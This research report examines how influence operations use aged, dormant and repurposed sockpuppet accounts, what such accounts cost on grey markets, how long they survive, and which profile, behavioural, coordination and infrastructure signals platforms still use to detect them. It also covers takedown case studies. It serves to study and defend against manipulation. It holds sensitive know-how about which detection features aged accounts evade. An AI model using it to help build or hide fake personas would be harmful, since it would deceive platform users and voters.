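# Dormant sockpuppet accounts and language models: what detection costs and which signals still work

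## What dormant sockpuppet accounts are and how platforms look for them

A sockpuppet account is a social media account whose operator hides behind an invented or borrowed identity. Authors have used them to review their own books, executives to praise their own companies, and governments to make a policy look more popular than it is. Some operators take an account that has existed for years, often with a long silence in its record, and give it a new name and a new cause instead of registering a new account for each purpose. Platforms and researchers have spent more than a decade building systems to detect fake accounts, and many of those systems relied on clumsy, repetitive writing and recent registration dates. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fluent posts at almost no cost, and operators who use old accounts avoid having a recent registration date.

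### Sockpuppets, bots and old accounts

Researchers disagree on how broadly to define "sockpuppet". In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied nine online comment communities and counted any account whose owner, the "puppetmaster", runs at least one other account. This definition doesn't require deception, and some of the 3,656 sockpuppets they found made no effort to pass as separate people. A narrower definition requires a false identity. It fits influence campaigns better because it includes a person who runs a single account under a borrowed identity and excludes someone who just keeps separate work and private accounts.

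A bot is an account that software operates. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, describes bots that share news or answer customers as well as bots that spread disinformation, so an account isn't abusive just because it is automated. A sockpuppet doesn't have to be automated at all, since a person may write all its posts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with African information ecosystems, distinguishes simple botnets, synthetic personas that people still direct, and "swarms" of AI agents that maintain identities and adapt to feedback with some independence. The parts of such swarms already exist, but there is no proof yet that fully autonomous ones are in wide use.

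An aged account is one registered long before its present use, whether or not it was active in between. A dormant account has a long stretch of no visible activity, though its owner may still log in and read without leaving a public trace. Repurposing means changing an account's identity or purpose while keeping its age and followers. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2023) counts only changes that hide the account's past from the public. It excludes the handover of @POTUS to a new US president, which is public knowledge, but includes harmless changes, such as a cat-video page that becomes a fitness page and keeps its audience.

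A hypothetical account shows how the labels overlap. A student registers it in 2013, posts about cycling for two years, gains 900 followers and loses interest. By 2021 the account is aged and dormant, but nobody has used it to deceive. In 2026 a stranger gets hold of it, deletes the cycling posts, renames it to pose as a nurse in Ohio and starts posting about an election. It is now a repurposed account and a sockpuppet, still aged but no longer dormant. It is also a bot if software does the posting. If the student had returned in 2026 to post about cycling instead, the account would have the same age and the same gap in activity, but the platform would have no reason to remove it. A new account registered for the fake nurse would also be a sockpuppet, but it would have no history.

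### From registration to removal

Platforms first check accounts at registration. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) describes opening test accounts under invented names. Google asked for a phone number for each new account but accepted the same number for two. When the researchers tried to open several Facebook accounts in quick succession, Facebook immediately blocked the extra ones. An account that is years old has already passed this stage.

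Operators may leave an account idle or keep it active until they need it. Elmas and colleagues describe people who create fake accounts and leave them idle to age, others who buy or hijack accounts, and others who keep a decoy persona active to attract followers. One account in Turkey posed as an attractive young woman and posted romantic quotations until it had 40,000 followers. It then changed hands on an underground forum. During the 2015 elections it reappeared under a name that mocked a pro-opposition civic group, and in September 2022 it still had 34,000 of its followers.

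Operators often remove old tweets when they give an account a new identity. In the sample that Elmas and colleagues labelled by hand, about 32% of repurposings came with a loss of old tweets, against 5% of other username changes. Long silences before the switch were more common among repurposed accounts that Twitter had tied to state-backed campaigns. Popular accounts in general did not show the same pattern, so dormancy often precedes repurposing but is not necessary for it.

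Once in use, the account may post its own messages or only amplify those of others. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, describe a botnet that posted random *Star Wars* quotations and went unnoticed for years. They warn that such quiet fakes can later inflate someone's popularity or push a message. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended only about a fifth of the roughly 106,500 popular accounts that Elmas and colleagues flagged as probably repurposed. They suggest that the share may be low because Twitter's rules did not explicitly forbid repurposing. An operator can also wipe and rename an account before anyone investigates, then use it in another campaign.

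### Why age and followers were worth having, and why accounts sat silent

Users take a follower count as a rough sign that an account is worth hearing. According to Elmas and colleagues, many platforms also judge credibility partly by creation date, followers and engagement, so a newcomer using an old account can get past a filter meant for low-quality content. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) records that Twitter explicitly required a minimum account age for its paid check mark, which it later relaxed to 30 days.

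Detectors also use account age as a sign that an account is human. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, trained classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts that reviewers had labelled by hand as human or bot. The bots were on average about 1,430 days old and the humans about 2,420, and account age had the most weight in the model that combined all the features. An operator who buys an old account therefore gets one whose age is more typical of a human's account.

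One explanation for dormancy is that running a persona takes a lot of work. Common Dreams (2011) carried a report on a US Central Command contract for software that would let one service member run up to ten personas, each with a convincing background and history. The contract allowed for up to 50 such operators. A limit of ten personas per person, even with purpose-built software, suggests that each one took considerable attention to keep believable. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite the 2016 Twitter campaign of Russia's Internet Research Agency as an example of how cost and pace constrain operations that people run by hand. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

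Operators may leave accounts idle to save labour, since an idle account needs no one to write its posts, but that motive is inferred. Elmas and colleagues suggest two other explanations for a long gap in activity. The owner may have stopped using the account and later sold it, or a hijacker may have taken an account whose owner was no longer there to complain. These cases can look identical to an outside observer.

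### Five families of signal

Ferrara sorts the early detection methods into four families by the data they used: activity, account metadata, content and network. This report adds a fifth family, which uses evidence that mostly stays inside the platform.

Profile signals are the name, handle, biography, picture, registration date and follower counts. Most are public, but they describe the account as it is now. The Ohio nurse's profile page doesn't mention the cyclist, and Elmas and colleagues could recover old usernames only because the Internet Archive had kept a 1% sample of public tweets. Outsiders could see more after 21 November 2025, when X began to roll out a panel called "About this account". According to Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), the panel shows username changes and the country where an account is based. Within days, Axios (2025)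 reported that an account sharing pro-Trump content with over 50,000 followers appeared to be in Nigeria. That is suggestive at most, since X pays popular creators and whoever runs the account may only want the money. Human Rights Watch objected that some of the locations were reportedly wrong and that the panel endangers dissidents who have fled abroad.

Text signals come from the wording of posts, such as repeated phrases, odd syntax and a narrow range of topics. Anyone who can read the posts can use these signals. They worked because older bots ran on templates, and Ferrara expects detectors that depend on such signals to struggle against fluent models. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a detector for bots that use language models, scores how machine-written a text looks but uses the score only as an auxiliary signal, because current models can evade such tests.

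A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in what an account does and when, measured without relying on its wording. *TRACE-Bot* turns part of each account's history into a string of letters representing original posts, retweets and replies, then looks for patterns in it. To find bought accounts, Katyal suggests looking for an abrupt change in behaviour, such as six years of quiet hobby posts followed by six weeks of coordinated political messaging. This should show up in the timeline even when the profile looks normal, but Katyal did not test the idea. Outsiders can try it on the posts that remain, while the platform may also have records of logins and deletions.

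Coordination signals are similarities or links between accounts that independent users would rarely show. Malkamäki and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The analyst lists the links, hashtags and retweets each account shared, then connects pairs of accounts whose lists overlap. The connection is stronger when the overlap is larger, but items that everybody shares get less weight. The analyst then removes weak connections and treats the remaining clusters as suspects. Analysts usually consider timing too, but the window is hard to set because a few seconds misses real coordination and several hours catches strangers reacting to the same news. Outsiders can do this with public data if the platform lets them collect enough of it. Fans and protesters also act in concert, so a cluster is only a reason to look closer.

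Infrastructure signals are shared devices, internet addresses, phone numbers and registration patterns, most of which only the platform can see. Disqus, the company that hosted the comment sections Kumar and colleagues studied, gave them anonymised internet addresses. They first excluded the busiest addresses, which might belong to an office network or a country-wide proxy. They then linked two accounts if both had posted from the same address in the same discussion within 15 minutes, and had done this in at least three discussions. Phone numbers can be just as useful. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a study of what fake identities cost when they share resources, draws on an earlier measurement of Google accounts in which phone clusters of five or more contained 58% of the abusive accounts.

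### How to read a detector's score

Katyal set aside 730 accounts for testing, 314 of them bots, and ran two models on them. The text model used the biography and one sampled post. The history model used account age, follower counts, posting rates and the make-up of the profile and handle.

| Model | Bots it flagged | Bots it missed | Humans it flagged | Humans it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
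| History | 277 | 37 | 14 | 402 |
| Text | 213 | 101 | 54 | 362 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots. It is 95% for the history model (277 of 291) and 80% for the text model. Recall is the share of all bots that the model flags, which is 88% for history and 68% for text. The false positive rate is the share of humans that the model wrongly flags, which is 3.4% for history and 13% for text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. It is 0.92 for history and 0.73 for text.

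These figures all depend on the threshold for flagging an account, but the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The history model had an AUC of 0.98 and the text model 0.84.

F1 can make a detector look better than it is, because it doesn't count the humans correctly left alone. On a test set in which most of the accounts were repurposed, one of Elmas and colleagues' classifiers had an F1 of 92% while wrongly flagging 37% of the innocent accounts, so they judged performance on that set by AUC. Precision can also mislead, because it falls as hostile accounts become rarer. Bots made up 43% of Katyal's test accounts, a far higher share than a platform would normally expect among the accounts it checks.

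AUC also depends on the unit of analysis. Kumar and colleagues reached 0.90 when testing whether two accounts had the same owner, but only 0.68 when testing whether a single account was a sockpuppet. Part of that gap may come from their labels, since they had found the sockpuppets by looking for pairs that posted close together.

The history model's good results are weaker evidence for dormant accounts than they seem, because the data date from 2017 and 2018 and, as Katyal concedes, bought aged accounts can evade the age features. The Ohio nurse account, for example, has a real registration date and 900 real followers.

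### What each side pays

Detection economics compares what a working fake account costs its operator with what a correct removal costs the platform. The operator pays to register or buy an account, keep the persona believable, and replace the account when the platform catches it. Using one SIM card to verify several accounts spreads its price, but it also creates the phone clusters that platforms look for. The platform pays for its checks and for reviewers' time, and it also loses out whenever it removes a real person. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, regard the contest as lopsided because attackers can vary their content and probe the defences cheaply, while defenders bear the cost of verification and lose users' trust through false positives. Schroeder and colleagues accordingly ask defences to make operations more expensive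 and discovery more likely, rather than to stop every operation.

A language model makes writing easier, but it cannot backdate a registration or supply a phone number. When Katyal mechanically rewrote the bots' tweets to match human habits in links, hashtags and capital letters, the text model's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.79, while the history model's did not change. The test did not use a language model, which could change far more.

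Upkeep is the harder case because language models can write an account's posts. If operators left personas silent to save labour, they no longer need to, and an account that posts regularly from its first day has no gap for a detector to find. Katyal expects such patiently built "sleeper" accounts to defeat detection features based on account age altogether. We therefore need the evidence from markets, takedowns and experiments to determine which of the operator's expenses and tasks language models reduce.

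## What fake and aged accounts cost, and how many survive

Operators can buy accounts instead of registering them, and researchers have been measuring that trade since at least 2012. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 sellers of Twitter accounts for ten months and, with Twitter's permission, bought 121,027 accounts from them. The median price was four cents per account. Sellers filled 70% of the orders within a day, and their prices barely changed.

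Some sellers advertised "pre-aged" accounts, which were months old and came with a biography and other profile details. Thomas and colleagues explain that Twitter would disable a new account on weak early signs of misbehaviour but required much stronger evidence to disable an older one, to avoid harming legitimate users. The accounts they bought had been in stock for a median of 31 days, and one seller's for a median of 323. "Aged" in that market therefore meant weeks or months old, much younger than an account opened a decade ago.

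The researchers left the accounts they bought idle, so the study also measured how many dormant fakes were suspended. Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of them, excluding accounts that dishonest sellers had resold to spammers. At the time, Twitter mostly detected fakes by their behavior, such as posting spam links, and these accounts did nothing. The rate varied a lot by seller. Twitter suspended 57% of the accounts from sellers on one freelance-work site, who did little to keep their accounts from looking related, but only 5% of those from sellers with their own web shops.

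Registration evidence worked far better. Thomas and colleagues built a classifier from each seller's naming habits and the traces its software left during sign-up, and used it to find several million accounts, many of them still unsold. Twitter suspended nearly all of these. The researchers then bought another 14,067 accounts, and 90% were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later they bought 6,879 more, and the share fell to 54% because the sellers had begun to restock. The classifier relied on patterns left by mass production, and an account that a real person once opened for their own use, like the cyclist's, would show none of them.

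### The price of a phone number

Accounts that have passed extra registration checks cost more. Thomas and colleagues paid an average of $47 per thousand for Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address and $30 per thousand for accounts without one. They also saw phone-verified Facebook accounts offered at $0.45 to $1.50 each, while unverified ones cost about $0.10.

Most platforms now text a code to a new user's phone, and grey-market sellers will receive that code for a customer. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied the prices in this market in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, and their group at Cambridge publishes them daily as the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. According to the index's *Methodology*, the group found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic, and from the top ten chose five with open data on prices and stock and comparable services. (The university's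 account says that the index uses four at any one time.) A script records the price and the number of verifications on offer for each platform in each country. At its launch in July 2024, the index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions.

The index records offers rather than sales and weights each price by the number of verifications on offer, so a seller with a huge, cheap stock lowers the average even if nobody buys from it.

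The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for verifying a fake account in the year to July 2025. Verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The global average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn. Telegram ($0.89) and WhatsApp ($1.02) cost far more. The gap between platforms can be even wider within one country. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, suggested to the newspaper that stricter vetting may explain the higher prices for messaging apps.

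A low price doesn't guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% of the time with another. They attribute much of the difference to the type of phone number. Many platforms block cheap virtual numbers, which can often be identified from their metadata, while a number on an ordinary carrier's SIM looks like any customer's. At a 21% success rate, an operator needs nearly five attempts per account on average, so the cheapest listing may not yield the cheapest working account. A platform can also block an account after it passes the phone check, and WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it screens users with other technical and behavioural signals.

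To look for political demand, the team also examined fake account prices on eight platforms over the 30 days before each of 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the university reports no such rise for platforms like Facebook and Instagram. Its explanation is that users of the two messaging apps can see which country a phone number comes from, so an influence operation has to register accounts locally. On Facebook, an account registered in one country can post about another's election and few readers will notice.

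That explanation is plausible, but price data can't show who was buying. Flat prices on Facebook also don't mean that nobody prepared fake accounts for those elections. An operator who had built up a stock of accounts years earlier would have had no reason to buy verifications in the month before the vote, so the index could miss the accounts of most interest here.

The index also doesn't show what an account's age adds to its price, because it only covers verifications, which are used to register new accounts. The University of Cambridge mentions smaller sellers who broker existing accounts or "farm" them by hand, but the index does not include their prices.

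### Prices on the second-hand market

The largest survey of existing accounts for sale is more than two years old. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) collected 38,253 listings from 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. About 40% of the listings gave a follower count, and 11,457 linked to the profile, so the researchers could look up its details and check whether it was still online.

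| Platform | Median asking price | Median followers advertised | Linked profiles no longer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 | 76,050 | 5.7% |
| X | $17 | 3,077 | 18.7% |
| Instagram | $298 | 26,998 | 46.4% |
| TikTok | $755 | 20,807 | 48.0% |
| YouTube | $759 | 25,700 | 5.0% |

The median X account cost about 170 times as much as the average X verification in the Cambridge index. The listing gives a single price for everything the buyer may get, which can include a registration date, a posting history, an audience, a topic and sometimes advertising income. The effects of age and followers on price are especially hard to separate, because older accounts have had longer to gain followers. If a 2013 account with 20,000 followers costs more than a 2023 account with 2,000, the difference could be due to its age or its followers.

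Follower counts alone don't explain the prices. The median Facebook listing advertised about 25 times as many followers as the median X listing and cost slightly less. The advertised counts are also questionable. The median TikTok profile that the researchers could look up had one follower. Those profiles are a different subset from the listings that advertised a count, so this doesn't prove sellers lied, but it is a reason not to calculate a price per follower from the table.

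Over 70% of the linked profiles were less than about three and a half years old. Beluri and colleagues give the share created before 2020 as 30% in one place and under 25% in another. They also read 65 posts on underground forums, where sellers mentioned whether an account was aged, but the study doesn't break prices down by age.

Measuring how much age adds to an account's price would require comparing accounts on the same platform, with similar audiences and topics but different registration dates. No published study appears to have done this. The most obvious candidate, *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025), did not estimate the effect of age. The study collected 25,404 listings from one large marketplace between October 2024 and March 2025 and found that prices per 1,000 followers varied widely by topic. In some categories the median was well above the $16.52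 that an earlier study had found for artificial followers, which suggests that buyers pay extra for a real audience with a known interest.

In the data from Cuevas and colleagues, the average asking price was about $5,400, while the 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount averaged $731. They suspect that publicly recorded sales lean towards smaller and cheaper accounts, so the gap doesn't measure how much buyers haggle. Still, it makes totals based on asking prices hard to trust. In the 2024 survey, 345 listings above $20,000 made up 59% of the $64 million total advertised value.

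Older accounts probably sell for more, since sellers have advertised age since at least 2012. The $17 median for X doesn't show how much more, because most of the accounts for sale were recent. The verified badge separated humans from bots well in the older data that Katyal used, but Katyal expects it to be a weaker signal since X began selling verification in late 2022. Registration date would be a similarly poor guide to who is behind an account if ten years of history cost only a few dollars more than one year.

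### How many of them survive

Beluri and colleagues found that 2,259 of the 11,457 linked profiles, or 19.7%, were no longer available, and they call this share the platforms' "blocking efficacy". The true share of blocked accounts is probably lower. X's lookup response distinguishes banned accounts from those their owners deleted or renamed, but the researchers counted both toward the 19.7%. The other four platforms only reported that the page or profile didn't exist. A buyer who repurposes an account usually changes its username, so some of the "blocked" accounts may have been sold and used under a new name.

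YouTube allows a cleaner measurement because every channel keeps the same identifier when its name changes. Cuevas and colleagues used these identifiers to follow 4,641 channels that had been listed for sale. About 85% were still online after 200 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 87.5%. During the study, 1,024 of the channels took on a new identity, typically about a month after being listed. Those channels were no more likely to disappear than the rest, and they kept gaining subscribers. The researchers had expected more suspensions, since selling a channel probably breaks YouTube's rules.

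Bulk engagement bots fared much worse in a recent test. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, regularly buys fake engagement to see how platforms respond. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest round. The researchers set up 28 accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025, published 126 non-political posts, and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten providers. They identified 30,011 accounts that delivered the orders and checked five weeks later which were still there. They also recorded how much of the engagement remained after four weeks and what a basic fake account cost on three markets.

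| Platform | Price of a basic account (euro cents) | Accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 83% or 68% |

The seven platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Each platform counts equally in that average, so it doesn't mean that half of the 30,011 accounts disappeared. Without VKontakte, a Russian network with an exceptionally high removal rate, the average is 43%, still well above the 2024 figure. But the team also used a wider pool of providers this time, and a different mix of bots could account for some of the change.

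The NATO study gives differing figures for X and TikTok. X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions according to the summary, but 82% of the accounts according to the detailed results. The share of fake engagement that remained on TikTok is 83% in the text and 68% in the table. The text also groups TikTok with the weaker performers, behind Facebook, which fits only the higher figure. By either figure, most of the engagement the team had bought on TikTok was still there.

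Platforms didn't always remove a bot's engagement when they deleted its account. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the bots but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted over half without removing any engagement. An operator who only wants a post to look popular may not care whether the accounts that liked it still exist.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that higher account prices partly reflect stronger efforts by platforms to prevent fakes. VKontakte, which had by far the highest price and the highest removal rate, fits this explanation. But X accounts were among the cheapest, and most were gone within five weeks. This is probably because price mostly reflects how hard an account is to create, and a platform can be lax at registration but strict afterwards. TikTok accounts cost more than five times as much as X accounts, but 96% survived.

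User reports led to few removals. After the five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. X removed 2.5%. The reported accounts were probably the harder cases, because they had already got past the platforms' own checks.

None of these rates is a good estimate for an old account that someone runs as a believable person. The bots in the NATO test sell for cents and work for many customers at once. Accounts that liked the researchers' posts also promoted cryptocurrency scams and political pages, which gives a platform plenty of shared activity to detect. A persona with its own history that serves only one campaign leaves much less. The 8% of idle accounts that Twitter caught in 2013 and the roughly 15% of traded YouTube channels that vanished within 200 days are closer comparisons, but the Twitter accounts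 never posted and most of the channels had not changed identity. No one has published a survival rate for aged accounts that someone bought and then used as political personas.

The closest evidence in the NATO test comes from 28 accounts that the researchers ran themselves, at least one of them as an AI-generated persona. The accounts were new, with only a few on each platform. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all of the researchers' accounts there and X had removed two of four, in both cases for inauthentic behaviour. The two that X removed had been involved in fake-follower activity. Buying cheap engagement may therefore put a carefully made persona at risk, because it connects the persona to bots the platform is already removing in large numbers.

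## What takedown reports show about stockpiled and recycled accounts

Market prices show that old accounts are for sale, and takedown reports sometimes show who buys them. Until late 2022, Twitter published the tweets and profile details of many state-linked accounts it had removed, so outside researchers could see when an account was registered, when it had gone quiet and what it used to post about. Some influence operations bought or stole accounts that were many years old, while others mostly used accounts that were a few weeks old.

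### The Hong Kong accounts of 2019

In August 2019, during mass protests in Hong Kong, Twitter disclosed 936 accounts that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed operation against the protest movement. Twitter's *Information operations directed at Hong Kong* (2019) also mentions a spammier network of about 200,000 accounts, for which the company released no data. Twitter suspended these accounts before they had done much. The operators had registered many of them only after Twitter's first suspensions, so those were replacements rather than stockpiled accounts.

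Uren, Thomas and Wallis (2019), in *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall*, found that the oldest of these accounts dated from December 2007, though half were registered after August 2017. Many had been spam or marketing accounts. They had tweeted in Indonesian, Arabic, Korean and Russian, on subjects from British football to pornography. In October 2016 a tweet from one of them offered the account for auction with 14,000 followers, and four days later another read, "i just become the new owner". More than 630 tweets in the data contain phrases like "test new owner" or just "test". A tweet that reads only "test" may have nothing to do with a resale, so the number of real resale notices is probably lower.

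*Twitter's Hong Kong Archives* (2019), an analysis by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a clear example of a dormant account. @Licuwangxiaoyua was created in July 2009, posted promotions in English into 2010 and then stopped posting for almost ten years. In 2019 it resumed posting to denounce the Hong Kong protesters, and the old promotions were still on the account.

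Uren and colleagues think the operators bought established accounts because the Hong Kong protests moved too fast for them to build credible personas. This explains only part of the network, because at least some of the accounts had already been in political use for two years when the protests began. In all, 618 accounts had attacked Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman, in at least 38,732 tweets going back to April 2017. Only 112 accounts tweeted about Hong Kong, about 1,600 times in total.

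The followers that came with these accounts were nearly useless. ChinaTalk's *China's Hopeless Twitter Influence Operations*, a reanalysis of Twitter's data, found that the top account had 300,000 followers but only one tweet with at least 150 likes. Every tweet in the 2019 set with more than 1,000 likes promoted pornography. People who had followed an account for pornography or Indonesian phone deals didn't care about Hong Kong politics and often couldn't read Chinese.

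### What gave the accounts away

Twitter didn't explain in detail how it found the network. It mentioned large clusters of accounts amplifying the same messages, and some accounts that had connected from unblocked internet addresses in mainland China. Twitter is blocked there, so ordinary users need a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. An unblocked address suggests official permission, but only Twitter could see which addresses the accounts used.

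Outsiders found other patterns in the published data:

- **Registration dates.** DFRLab found that 119 accounts were registered on 30 August 2017 and another 97 on 16 August, together almost a quarter of the set.
- **Language.** The most retweeted accounts had posted in Arabic, English, Indonesian and Portuguese since 2011, and switched to Chinese only in late 2018.
- **Working hours.** ChinaTalk found that the accounts' posting times bore no relation to a Beijing working day as late as 2017, but matched one closely by 2019. The accounts also went quiet at weekends, when most of the protests took place.
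- **Automation.** Many accounts posted through the same third-party tool. Uren and colleagues found one that had repeated a tweet about Guo 41 times over seven months, always at 12 or 42 minutes past the hour.

Detecting these patterns doesn't require judging how well a post is written. The change in working hours is especially useful for identifying repurposed accounts, because it suggests that someone new is running the account. But it is hard to detect in a single account, since a few dozen tweets won't show a daily rhythm.

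An old registration date can make an account look more trustworthy or less. A date in 2017 is suspicious if 118 other accounts in the same campaign share it, and leaving the accounts to age doesn't change that shared date. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied accounts that tweeted about the 2020 US election and found more than a hundred bursts of account creation over ten years. Accounts created in those bursts were more likely to be bots.

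These patterns were easier to see once Twitter had picked out the accounts. The 2019 data doesn't show how many innocent accounts the same tests would have flagged across the platform.

### Operations that used newer accounts

Less than a year later, Twitter removed another network and linked it to the first through technical evidence. Twitter (2020) described 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 amplifiers meant to inflate the core accounts' engagement. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020), most of the core accounts were only weeks old when they began tweeting about COVID-19 in late January. Some had sat idle since September 2019 and didn't start until March. Most had fewer than ten followers and no biography.

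It isn't clear why the operators switched to newer accounts. Twitter may have removed most of their old stock in 2019, or they may have decided that bought accounts weren't worth the money. ChinaTalk suggests that Twitter had become quicker at spotting the accounts, which would leave them little time to gain followers. *Sockpuppets Spin COVID Yarns* (Miller, Molter and colleagues, 2020) notes that the public data set did not include the amplifiers. These made up about 86% of the accounts Twitter described, so the ages of most of the network are also unknown.

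Other operations also relied mostly on new accounts. Most of the 926 accounts that Twitter attributed to the Thai army were created in December 2019 or January 2020, and most of their tweets were from February 2020. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Cuba, the Internet Research Agency* reports that 684 of the accounts had no followers. In late 2023, Meta publicly named 85 accounts on X that it had traced to China. At least 65 of them were less than eight months old.

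Some operators age their own accounts before using them. Russia's Internet Research Agency waited an average of 177 days between registering an account and sending its first tweet, according to the security company Symantec's analysis *Twitterbots*. The agency's most retweeted account, which posed as a group of Tennessee Republicans, dated only from November 2015 and gained nearly 150,000 followers in under two years, apparently with a person running it by hand. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) found that the Chinese-language spambots active in May 2024 had all been registered in April. DFRLab suspects that the operators leave accounts unused for a few weeks to make suspension less likely.

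### Handle switching and revived accounts

The Stanford researchers use the term "handle switching" for repurposing an account by changing its username. One example is a network of 33 accounts that Twitter linked to the Saudi government. *Royal Sockpuppets and Handle Switching* (Grossman, H. and Ross, 2020) traces the network's tweets back to 2010. From late 2018, several accounts appear to have changed their usernames and deleted their earlier tweets, and some then posed as dissident members of the Qatari royal family or a Qatari government in exile. One had more than a million followers. In May 2020 the network spread a false rumour of a coup in Qatar, which drew a few thousand interactions. Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, exposed part of the network at the time.

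The supposed government in exile used an account created in 2016 that had more than 90,000 followers. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of February 2021 Twitter Takedowns* (2021) cites strong evidence that the account didn't use that name before 2020, and suggests that it may have built its following by trading follows with other users. The same analysis describes an account created in 2014, part of a network with ties to the Armenian government, that was renamed in 2020 to impersonate Azerbaijan's foreign minister. Users called out the fakes in both networks, and the Armenian ones never had more than a few hundred followers. Even so, a Google information panel about one of the impersonated officials linked to the fake account. Several of those officials had no account of their own to compete with the fake one.

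Old accounts also appear in more recent Russian operations. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024) examined seven X accounts that used the branding of fake news sites from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign. Five dated from 2011, and one of these had no visible tweets from before July 2023. The researchers thought X should check whether it had been repurposed. They couldn't tell from outside whether the account had not tweeted for almost twelve years or somebody had deleted its earlier tweets.

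The security company Alethea found a larger group while investigating a related Russian operation in September 2024. Its *Stormkiller* report describes 77 accounts that posted original material, and the company suspects that as many as 56 of them once belonged to real users. Some accounts had stopped posting in 2013 or 2014 and resumed in 2024, often in a different language, such as English instead of Turkish or Portuguese. Some profiles had conflicting names or genders.

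A botnet of at least 420 batch-created accounts, all with Turkish names, often reposted material from these accounts within the same minute. One video got at least 76 reposts in under 60 seconds. When Alethea published its findings, 70 of the 77 main accounts were still active, while X had suspended most of the botnet. Age may have helped the main accounts survive, but the botnet also had a different role, and mass reposting within a minute is easy to detect regardless of an account's age.

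Takedown data often can't show whether an operator bought an old account or stole it. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Astroturfing* describes accounts praising China's response to COVID-19 that had new names and deleted posts, but it doesn't establish whether they were bought or stolen. There is some direct evidence of purchases. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the research company Graphika traced part of a Chinese state-linked operation to a network of account sellers in April 2026 and placed the intermediary in Bangladesh.

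### X's two statements in 2026

By far the largest claim about stockpiled accounts came from Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, in a reply on social media. On 30 January 2026 he wrote that the Chinese government floods X's search results with pornography during political unrest. Asked how it could still do so after X had tightened registration, he said it had 5 to 10 million accounts "registered before I locked down signup", as quoted in Domino Theory's *X says China floods site with porn to drown out unrest*.

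If that is right, the pool is at least 25 times as large as the 200,000-account network of 2019. But The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* points out that X released no data, identified no accounts and didn't explain how it got the number. The statement also doesn't establish that the accounts are very old. Bier joined X in July 2025, so if the new restrictions came after that, some of the accounts could have been only months old in January.

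Researchers have also disputed whether the Chinese state is behind this kind of spam. During the protests against COVID-19 restrictions in November 2022, Twitter searches for Chinese cities returned large numbers of escort advertisements. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* quotes a Stanford researcher who noticed that many of the advertisements came from accounts dormant for years. Some observers took this as a sign that the government was using accounts it had held in reserve.

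Stanford FSI's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* (2022) argues that much of the surge in spam was an illusion. Twitter took days to remove spam, so any search would find the most spam in the few days before it. A search on 29 November for 39 city names showed a peak on the 27th and 28th. When the researchers repeated it on 8 December, the peak on the 28th had shrunk by almost half. A separate search on 4 December showed an even higher peak in the two days before it, although the protests had largely ended, and the spam had also been common before the protests began.

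Stanford FSI adds that long dormancy is very common among ordinary spam accounts and is no "smoking gun" for state involvement. This is good evidence against the popular reading of November 2022. It can't settle Bier's claim, because X may have had internal evidence, or the claim may refer to later episodes. Outsiders can't tell without X's data.

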